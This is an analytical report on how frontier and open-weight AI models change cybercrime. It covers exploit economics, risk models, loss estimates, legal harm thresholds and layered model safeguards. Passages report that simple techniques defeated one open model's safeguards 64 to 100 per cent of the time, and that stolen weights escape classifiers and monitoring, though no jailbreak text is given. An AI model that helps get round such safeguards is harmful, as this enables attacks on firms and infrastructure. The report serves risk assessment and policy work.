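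Prices are an imperfect guide to how hard an exploit is to make. A buyer may be paying for exclusive use, or betting that the flaw will stay unpatched for a while. Governments are major customers and can afford to bid prices up. Some sellers refuse to deal with criminals, so a criminal who can afford an exploit may still struggle to buy it. Development cost can also understate the difficulty of getting an exploit, because few people have the skill to make one and an attacker with the money may not be able to hire them.

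Most cybercrime does not need an exploit this good. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, September 2026) said that opportunistic attackers were still succeeding with flaws that were years old, and that there was no sign yet of a rise in zero-day use. On this view, criminals avoid extra work, so they would adopt AI quickly if it could run the entire attack for them.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy. AI agents that attackers run privately could therefore change that economy by helping with many tasks at once, with one person supervising a team of agents through a series of break-ins. The Google study gives this some support, since it found that costs are spread more evenly across the stages for major data breaches than for other attacks.

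So the leap in exploit writing in 2026 matters most for worms and for attacks on well-defended software. Ordinary criminals probably gain more from cheap labour, which models much weaker than Mythos Preview can supply.

### When small targets begin to pay

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain how cheap labour could change which victims criminals choose. They describe the value of an attack to a criminal with a simple equation:

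**value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit**

A criminal pays for an exploit once, however many victims there are. This favours attacks on popular software, even though such software is usually the best protected. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so the smaller program tends not to be worth attacking.

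The next table uses invented numbers for an attack that is assumed to reach 1 per cent of a program's users and make a $10 profit from each.

| Invented case | Victims | Income | Cost of exploit | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with 10 million users, human labour | 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | +$600,000 |
| Program with 10,000 users, human labour | 100 | $1,000 | $20,000 | −$19,000 |
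| Program with 10,000 users, cheap model | 100 | $1,000 | $500 | +$500 |

A profit of $500 is small, but a model can repeat the work on another program at the same low cost. A thousand such programs would bring in $500,000, almost as much as the popular program. Obscure software has had some protection because nobody could make money by attacking it, and cheap exploits remove that protection.

AI could also raise the profit per victim. Criminals who infect thousands of machines usually treat every victim alike, for example by encrypting all the files and demanding a ransom, because studying each victim takes too long. A model can read what is on each machine and adapt the demand. Carlini and colleagues expect models to let attackers study each victim closely while still reaching many.

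Models make mistakes, but these make attacks only slightly less profitable. If 10 per cent of attempts fail, the attacker loses about 10 per cent of the value.

In 2025 the cost of running the models still limited some of these attacks. Carlini and colleagues had language models search about half a million company emails for passwords, and a model found roughly twice as many as a conventional tool. But the model's search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, so using the model was worthwhile only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. The researchers expected prices to keep falling until such attacks became profitable.

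Carlini and colleagues' model covers a capable criminal group that wants money. It leaves out spies and saboteurs, who may accept a financial loss. In 2025 they also thought that AI models would give well-resourced states little help, because human experts were still better at finding and exploiting flaws. The results from Mythos Preview and its successors have weakened that assumption, and the cost term may now be falling for well-defended software too.

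The equation measures what the attacker gains, which can be far less than what the victims lose. A small firm might pay a $5,000 ransom after losing several times as much in trade. Criminals still have to collect and launder their money, which could become the new bottleneck if break-ins become cheap.

### The layers of safeguards

A company that runs its model on its own computers can use several safeguards to make it harder for an attacker to use the model's abilities. The right-hand column of this table is a judgement based on how each safeguard works.

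| Safeguard | How it works | Whom it should mainly stop |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. | Hobbyists and others who simply ask for help |
| Classifiers | Separate AI systems check requests and answers, and block or divert those that look like hacking. | Hobbyists and many individual professionals |
| Monitoring | The company looks for patterns of misuse across many requests and bans the accounts responsible. | Criminals who need heavy or repeated use |
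| Vetted access | The company offers its least restricted model only to people or organisations it has checked. | Anyone who cannot pass as an approved user or get in through one |
| Security of the weights | The company guards the model's parameters (its weights) against theft. | States, the best-resourced criminal groups and dishonest insiders |

Experts surveyed by Halstead and Righetti expected safeguards to hold back mainly lower-skilled attackers. Safeguards would still matter a lot, because nearly all attackers are lower-skilled. But they would provide the least protection against the people who could already do the most harm.

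Developers differ widely in how well their safeguards work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did have some safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques overcame them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The gap is large, though Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and more elaborate techniques might still work against Claude models.

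Refusals and classifiers have a particular weakness in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. A software maker may need an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. Strict safeguards obstruct that work, and loosening them to allow it also helps criminals.

Vetted access avoids some of this problem by checking who is asking as well as what they ask for. But it depends on the security of the organisations the company approves, as unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors showed.

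All the other safeguards depend on weight security, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model privately, without the company's classifiers or monitoring. Few attackers could steal the weights from a well-guarded company, but the states with the most reason to try are among them.

### Head starts and the time repairs take

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave vetted users access so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI's Trusted Access scheme also gives vetted users more help with security work than the general public gets. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both companies require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

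Glasswing's head start lasted about five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by late September Fasano and colleagues judged that malicious actors had access to similarly capable models, citing GLM-5.3 as their example. At least one other developer had therefore reached this level sooner than Anthropic forecast in June.

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in five months. But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the update.

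Repairs take time because someone who knows the software has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. For many open-source projects, that person is a volunteer. The benefit of giving defenders a head start depends on how many dangerous flaws get repaired before attackers find them, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of it.

Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this with Firefox, whose fixes become public before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

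A hobbyist in TA1 could afford that. The victim has to visit the attacker's website, so these are not elite exploits, and their cost is not directly comparable with the $100,000 or more that Halstead and Righetti give. But the low cost shows that a fix now needs to reach users very soon after it becomes public.

A longer head start might have helped more. Halstead and Righetti thought defenders could begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, and Glasswing's lead ended just before then. Some of the people they surveyed doubted that even four months of early access would be enough.

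### Models without safeguards

AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the model's parameters. Users can often undo an open-weight model's refusal training as well. The developer cannot restore these safeguards later, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first limited the model to selected security partners in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it published the parameters after two weeks of safety evaluation. This gave defenders very little time to fix vulnerabilities.

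Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it scored below those two but above every other model Z.ai tested. The CyberGym result is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking, because the top scores on that test are already close to the maximum and Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model, which may have lowered its score.

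Independent testers put GLM-5.3 further behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests to estimate in October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, which makes GLM-5.3 about equal to the best closed models of late March and April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

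This overlaps with AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months, which was based on different tests and an earlier model, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The lag seems longer for hacking than for AI in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in overall capability, as of May 2026. The two estimates are from different months, so the difference could partly reflect a change over time.

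A lag of six or seven months makes a substantial difference in ability when models improve this fast. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model that far behind would manage tasks between a half and a third as long. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. AISI found in December that openly available models had improved while the gap had broadly held, so attackers can do more with an open model than they could a year ago.

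*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concluded as early as June that these capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious actors. In Uren's reading, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had come to the same view and were urging organisations to prepare.

### The dispute over how much open models matter

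An attacker who downloads a model still needs computers powerful enough to run it and software tools that let it work effectively. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this objection in April, soon after the announcement of Mythos Preview, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end Nvidia chips, at around $10,000 a day, but stressed that these figures were not reliable.

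At that price, an individual professional would spend an entire operation's budget in one day, while a TA3 group could run the model for 100 days. If Lambert's guess were right, an open-weight Mythos would help organised criminals and states much more than lone hackers.

But Lambert now seems to have underestimated what smaller models can do. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of the 8 trillion Lambert assumed, yet Fasano and colleagues put it in the same class as Mythos Preview for building exploits.

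Open models are also cheap to use. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

AISI based those figures on the developers' advertised prices for using the models. A company that hosts a model can still watch for misuse, so an attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy suitable hardware, which takes more money and skill. The computing cost is still an obstacle for hobbyists, though a much smaller one than Lambert described.

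The objection about tools is harder to assess. AISI did little to tune its set-up for open-weight models and still found them only 4 to 7 months behind, so these models can evidently perform well without their developers' private tools. However, AISI's testers are specialists, so their results do not show how much a hobbyist would get out of the same model.

AISLE found that small open models can recognise several of the published flaws that Anthropic had identified with Mythos Preview. This bears on both objections, because small models are the cheapest to run, and it suggests that withholding a large model does less to keep flaws secret than one might expect. But AISLE tested the models on flaws that had already been found, so the result is weak evidence of who could discover new ones or exploit them.

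Lambert also sees benefits in open models. Organisations could adapt them to check their own software, and would not have to rely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. A country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology while other countries kept developing it. Fasano and colleagues, who are much more worried about GLM-5.3, agree that it can help defenders too.

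In the autumn, Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, the leak would have increased cyberattacks by accelerating existing trends. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. At the end of that month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this view but admitted to being "nervous about it". Lambert now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period of adjustment in the software industry. The Firefox experiment still reassured Lambert somewhat, because an attacker with a working exploit would also have had to set up a website and get people to visit it.

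## How risk models turn capability into expected loss

Disputes like the one over open models are hard to settle because each side weighs many steps at once and reports only its conclusion. A risk model puts a number on each step between an AI model's ability and the damage from its misuse, so people can see which steps they disagree about. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published a general method for building risk models, along with a first application to cyberattacks.

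Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three quantities: how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain then happens, and the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the first quantity in two, because an AI model could bring in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. This gives four factors:

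**expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success**

As an invented example, suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $8 million a year. If an AI model raised each of these four factors by half, the loss would rise about fivefold, to roughly $40 million. Modest increases in several factors can therefore raise the expected loss more than a large increase in one.

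The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose evidence of AI ability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a given task.
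6. Combine the estimates into a range for the expected annual loss.

The first step leaves out most possible scenarios. The researchers' suggested categories allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), models nine, ranging from phishing by a hobbyist to espionage against a weapons manufacturer by a leading state. It favours kinds of attack that were already common, which makes the baseline easier to estimate but excludes attacks that only AI would make possible. The nine scenarios are also too narrow to add up to a figure for all cybercrime.

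### One ransomware scenario, factor by factor

The companion paper describes one baseline in detail. A criminal group of about ten people (TA3) attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, hostile software that keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays. The group enters through a known flaw in internet-facing software, steals and encrypts data, and hopes for a payment of around $100,000.

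Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so the researchers estimated one from assumptions. They assumed that eight ransomware gangs had about 700 affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with a gang's software. They also assumed that about 200 of these affiliates had ten members, that 40 per cent of those attacked firms of this size, that 40 per cent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 per cent of those got in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups in the world.

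Each of those shares is debatable. The researchers put the share that both steal and encrypt at 40 per cent, close to one report's finding that about 41 per cent of ransomware cases involved a second form of extortion. Other reports found data theft in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. Those figures include some thefts without encryption, but using them would have more than doubled the estimated number of groups and therefore the baseline loss. With low assumptions throughout, the researchers estimated that there was one group. With high assumptions, they estimated 40.

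The number of attempts is similarly uncertain. An estimate of how much work ten people could do suggested 150 attempts per group per year, and a calculation from past attacks suggested 350. The researchers settled on 200.

The table gives the baseline values. The two for collection and exfiltration come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that reproduces the full chain.

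| Factor | Baseline without AI |
|---|---|
| Groups carrying out this attack | 10 (range 1–40) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75–500) |
| Initial access succeeds | 60% |
| Execution succeeds | 50% |
| Privilege escalation succeeds | 70% |
| Lateral movement succeeds | 65% |
| Collection succeeds | 90% |
| Exfiltration succeeds | 85% |
| Impact succeeds (the files are encrypted) | 80% |
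| The victim pays | About 30% |

Each percentage assumes that the attacker has already completed the earlier steps. Multiplying the percentages for the seven technical steps gives a success rate of about 8.4 per cent. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed about 170 times, and about 50 victims would pay the ransom. The damage per success consists of the ransom and the cost of recovery.

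These figures are products of the most likely values. The expected number of attacks would be somewhat higher, because the range for the number of groups extends much further above ten than below it.

The chain also treats each step as pass or fail, and the attacker must pass every one. In a real intrusion, a step can partly succeed. An attacker who encrypts half of a firm's machines has still done damage, and one who leaves traces early may be caught later. The researchers accepted this simplification because a more realistic chain would have needed many more estimates.

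### From test scores to expert judgement

No data connect an AI model's benchmark score to the number of firms that criminals will attack with it, so SaferAI's method uses expert judgement. For each factor, an expert considers a series of test tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, the expert estimates what the factor's value would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve and attackers had full use of the model.

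The experts are meant to think about what else such a model could do, since no criminal needs to solve the test task itself. For each answer, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real flaws for which software makers had paid rewards. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each specialist had to estimate ten factors at five difficulty levels, or 50 sets of estimates. They then discussed their reasons in a meeting led by experienced forecasters and made a second round of estimates.

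Their discussion of the ransomware scenario shows that little of the problem is technical. Some doubted that AI would create many new groups, because the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is being accepted, and one gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without a gang by reusing old ransomware. They agreed that AI could save criminals a great deal of work, but were unsure whether criminals would want to attack more often and risk more attention from the police.

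The experts disagreed about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at getting victims to pay, and this was one of the widest disagreements about any step of the attack. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the experts had to guess from results on quite different tasks.

Experts agreed more closely on factors with a natural limit. Several expected a model that could solve the hardest tasks to get into small firms' networks nearly every time. Since the baseline for that step is already 60 per cent, even certain success at it would raise the chance of a complete attack only from 8.4 to about 14 per cent. Estimates varied much more for the number of attackers and the size of the damage, which have no such limit. The variation also grew as the test tasks got harder, so the method's estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

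Some experts also made plain mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task.

It is also hard to choose one task to represent an AI model's ability, because models do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench in autumn 2025 had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers added those ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks, starting from 1, whose sum did not exceed 113. The ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The rule is consistent, but it treats the 41st task as beyond the system, which had solved it, and credits the system with 12 tasks that it had failed.

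The results for "current" AI therefore describe models of October 2025, placed on the scale by a rough rule. The papers also give results for a hypothetical model that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues report that the leading score on Cybench had reached about 93 per cent by July 2026, so on that benchmark at least, the hypothetical model is now the better guide to current AI.

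### Combining the estimates

SaferAI combines the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities in which each link represents how one affects the probability of another. The network starts with the AI model's benchmark level, which affects the chance of success at each step, the number of attackers and the damage. Together, these determine the expected loss.

The simplest of the nine scenarios shows why the links matter. A hobbyist (TA1) gets into a firm's mailbox by phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message that tricks someone into giving access, and then alters a genuine invoice so that the payment goes to the wrong account. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we do not know whether the attacker has a weak or a capable AI model and consider both equally likely.

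| Invented case | Phishing works | Altered invoice is paid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI model | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Capable AI model | 30% | 40% | 12% |

The overall chance of success is the average of 2 and 12 per cent, which is 7 per cent. Averaging each step separately and then multiplying the averages gives 20 per cent times 30 per cent, or 6 per cent. This method gives too low a figure because it treats the steps as independent, when a capable model improves both at once. The error can become large when there are many steps.

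A network can also represent alternatives. If an attacker tries both phishing, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and exploiting a flaw, with an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 per cent. If the attacker can attempt only one, the network uses a different rule.

The last step is a simulation that picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of losses. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so each calculated loss does not mix one expert's pessimism about attackers with another's optimism about damage.

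The resulting range describes uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. If the range ran from $5 million to $20 million, the experts would be fairly sure that the long-run average lay between those figures, but a single bad year could still cost far more.

Both papers acknowledge that this probably understates the total when rare disasters cause much of the damage, because people struggle to allow for such events when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the extremes separately. They also point out that the network does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although a higher chance should attract more of them.

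### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues divide the help that AI gives attackers into three kinds. Two have formulas:

**efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI**

**volume uplift = (attempts × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts × attackers without AI)**

If AI raised the success rate in the ransomware scenario from 8.4 to 12.6 per cent, the efficacy uplift would be 1.5. If the number of groups rose from 10 to 15 and each made 300 attempts instead of 200, the volume uplift would be 2.25. Together they would multiply the number of successful attacks by almost 3.4. Volume uplift is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift, except that it also counts attempts by newcomers.

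Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims than before. It has no formula, but the researchers looked for it by modelling two kinds of attack, each against a small target and a large one.

The results showed little sign that AI shifts ransomware attacks towards large firms. The number of groups attacking small firms grew with AI ability, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The results for sabotage of electricity companies were mixed. AI drew relatively more attackers towards large companies, but successful attacks grew less against large companies than against small ones.

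The expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, most of all for phishing. It was significantly higher again with the hypothetical model that solves every task. No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts bring a greater risk of arrest. The results did not show AI consistently favouring either weak or strong attackers.

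In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, the expected loss fell. One reason given was that the AI tools of the time could mislead a skilled team and slow it down. But the researchers also found that part of the fall was an artefact of the method, because the estimators often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the upper end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same.

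All nine scenarios assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model and that defenders do not respond. The researchers make the first assumption because determined attackers could get around safeguards, and the second because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The first assumption is reasonable for an open-weight model, but too pessimistic for a well-guarded one.

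### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Human experts estimated uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms, because a single scenario can take specialists up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates by answering as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

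The human and simulated experts had only one scenario in common. On that scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70 per cent lower.

The second difference matters more because the factors multiply. If two factors are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 91 per cent too low. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

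It is not clear which group was closer to the truth. A minority of very high estimates pulled the humans' average above the middle half of the distribution. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because one language model played all five roles, so their opinions were not independent. They also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense when the harder level includes all the easier tasks.

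SaferAI did run some checks. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. They also found that the simulated experts gave similar answers whichever benchmark was used to describe the same AI model's ability. These tests show that the reviewer was paying attention and that the language model simulating the experts is consistent, but not that the estimates are correct.

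A real test of a risk model would compare its predictions with later events. If the model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and damage did not rise, that would count strongly against it. But AI models and attackers' methods are changing at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a change in crime to a particular level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

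### A $68 billion estimate and its parts

Anterola and colleagues went further in July 2026 and put a dollar figure on the harm from a particular level of capability, that of Mythos Preview. They wanted a common scale on which to compare different companies' safety thresholds. For each kind of attack, which they label *j*, they use the same basic equation:

**E[H_j] = N_j × P_success,j × h_j**

Here E[H_j] is the expected annual harm, N_j the number of attempts per year, P_success,j the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h_j the harm per success. Adding up the marginal damage for every kind of attack gives the total harm added by AI.

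They begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they use 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that public access to Mythos Preview without safety filters would increase attempts by 20 per cent, and that 12 per cent of the extra attempts would succeed. That gives 16 million extra attempts, 1.92 million extra successes and $19.2 billion of added harm.

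| Kind of attack (attacker tier) | Baseline loss | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover (TA1) | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Basic malware (TA1) | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud (TA2) | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware against smaller firms (TA2) | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware against large firms (TA3) | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12.0bn |
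| Data theft from large firms (TA3) | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| Zero-day attacks on well-defended organisations (TA4) | $25bn | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| Attacks through software suppliers (TA4) | $35bn | 5% | 1% | $0.18bn |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure (TA5) | $18bn | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01bn |
| National-scale compromise (TA5) | $12bn | 2% | 0.1% | Under $0.01bn |
| **Total** | **$500bn** | | | **$67.9bn** |

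The total is less precise than it looks because nearly every input is, as the researchers say, their own assumption. They chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion. The large share given to simple crime is therefore a modelling choice, and the rows are not ten separate findings.

That choice largely determines the result. About $50 billion of the added loss comes from the four simplest kinds of attack, which criminals could carry out with much weaker AI models. By the paper's calculation, an AI model that never completed AISI's simulated company network would still add $49.9 billion in losses. Only about $18 billion depends on the ability to run a whole intrusion, which made Mythos Preview unusual.

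The $18 billion estimate is also weakly supported, because it uses the 60 per cent success rate that Mythos Preview achieved on AISI's range, The Last Ones. That range is undefended, so the rate is a poor estimate of success against a real company.

Anterola and colleagues also give the 8.4 per cent from SaferAI's ransomware chain as another estimate of the same quantity, and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Part of the gap is expected, because the 8.4 per cent describes attackers without AI. But the paper's own baseline, also without AI, assumes that half of all ransomware attempts against large firms succeed. That is much harder to reconcile with SaferAI's figure, especially since SaferAI's targets were smaller and less well defended.

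Some assumptions make the total too high and others make it too low. The calculation gives defenders no benefit from AI, which matters most for phishing, fraud and basic malware, where the researchers think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented half of the added loss from these simpler attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it prevented three-quarters, to $30.7 billion. On the other hand, the calculation applies the higher success rates only to extra attempts, so it leaves out any help AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. Fully automated attacks could also increase the number of attempts by far more than 20 per cent.

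The paper then adjusts for how a company releases its AI model. It multiplies the added loss by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers.

| Who can use the AI model | Assumed exposure | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | 2 | $135.8bn |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9bn |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3bn |
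| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32bn |
| The company's own staff | Close to 0 | Under $0.01bn |

The exposure factors have no source. Where a row gives a range, the value depends on the attacker, since a state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a hobbyist can. The factor for safety filters is particularly important because most people use leading models with filters in place. It implies that filters stop only about half of the harm. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques never got past the safeguards on Claude models, which suggests that good filters stop more than half of the less skilled attackers, though nobody has measured the proportion.

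The researchers make only one strong claim, that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion a year. They show that this holds whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion, which give estimates of $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. The claim would also hold despite large errors in the other inputs, because the central estimate would fall below $1 billion only if the inputs were too high by a combined factor of about 68.

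Yet even the central estimate would be hard to check against actual losses. An extra $68 billion is about 14 per cent of the assumed baseline, and the uncertainty about that baseline spans a factor of ten, so a rise of that size could go undetected in the global total.

### Dollar thresholds in laws and company rules

The $1 billion comparison comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anterola and colleagues report that both laws require AI companies to deal with catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Companies' own rules vary more widely than these laws do.

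| Rule | Level of harm or ability | What the level is for |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Defines which risks companies must address |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Defines the "severe harm" that the framework aims to prevent |
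| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Enough help with major cyberattacks to cause added expected harm "at severe scale" | Triggers stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – |

OpenAI's figure is at least a hundred times the legal one, but OpenAI does not necessarily expect a hundred times more damage or tolerate all damage below its figure. It bases its safeguards on levels of model capability. A model reaches the "High" level, for example, if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI applied that level to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no corresponding trigger for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic withheld the model anyway.

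A legal definition of catastrophe sets how severe an event must be to count, but not how likely it is, so none of these figures is a forecast. Aviation rules specify both the event and an acceptable rate. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The $1 billion figure specifies no rate, so a company cannot tell from it whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an attack would be acceptable.

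Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger that isn't set in dollars. Companies would have to add safeguards once an AI model completed The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. The lower end of a statistical confidence interval would have to be above zero. This is meant to stop a single lucky run from activating the trigger, but with the kind of interval they specify, one success in any number of attempts is enough. The leading models have also moved on to much harder ranges, so the trigger is useful mainly for weaker models.

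Expected loss is also hard to compare with the legal figure because SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. Nearly three-quarters of that total comes from the four simplest kinds of attack, for which the paper assumes a loss of between $10,000 and $550,000 each time one succeeds. Such attacks could therefore cause many billions of dollars of damage in a year without any single one meeting the legal definition. Conversely, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $20 billion attack adds only $200 million to the expected annual loss, although its damage would be twenty times the legal threshold of $1 billion.

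## What past cyberattacks cost and how the figures were made

Every risk model needs a figure for the damage a successful attack does, and that figure has to come from past attacks, few of which have well-documented costs. Companies publish some of their own losses, but hardly anyone records their customers' losses, and several of the best-known totals have no published calculation.

### What counts as a loss

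Halstead and Righetti take their categories of economic damage from *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. They count the victims' direct losses and the indirect losses of others. Both kinds include revenue lost while business stopped, reduced consumption, the cost of cleaning or replacing machines, legal payouts and insurance costs.

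The Council considers the costs of investigating a break-in and notifying customers much easier to measure than the losses from stolen trade secrets and strategic plans. A firm may never learn that a competitor has its designs, let alone how many sales it lost as a result.

To get round this, the Council looked at share prices. In principle, a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect from it, so a fall on the news of an attack should include the costs that nobody can itemise. The Council collected news reports of 290 attacks and breaches at 186 companies between January 2000 and January 2017, and compared each company's shares with the market over the following seven days. The shares lost 0.8 per cent on average. Theft of intellectual property caused the steepest fall, 6.3 per cent, but the sample included only five such thefts.

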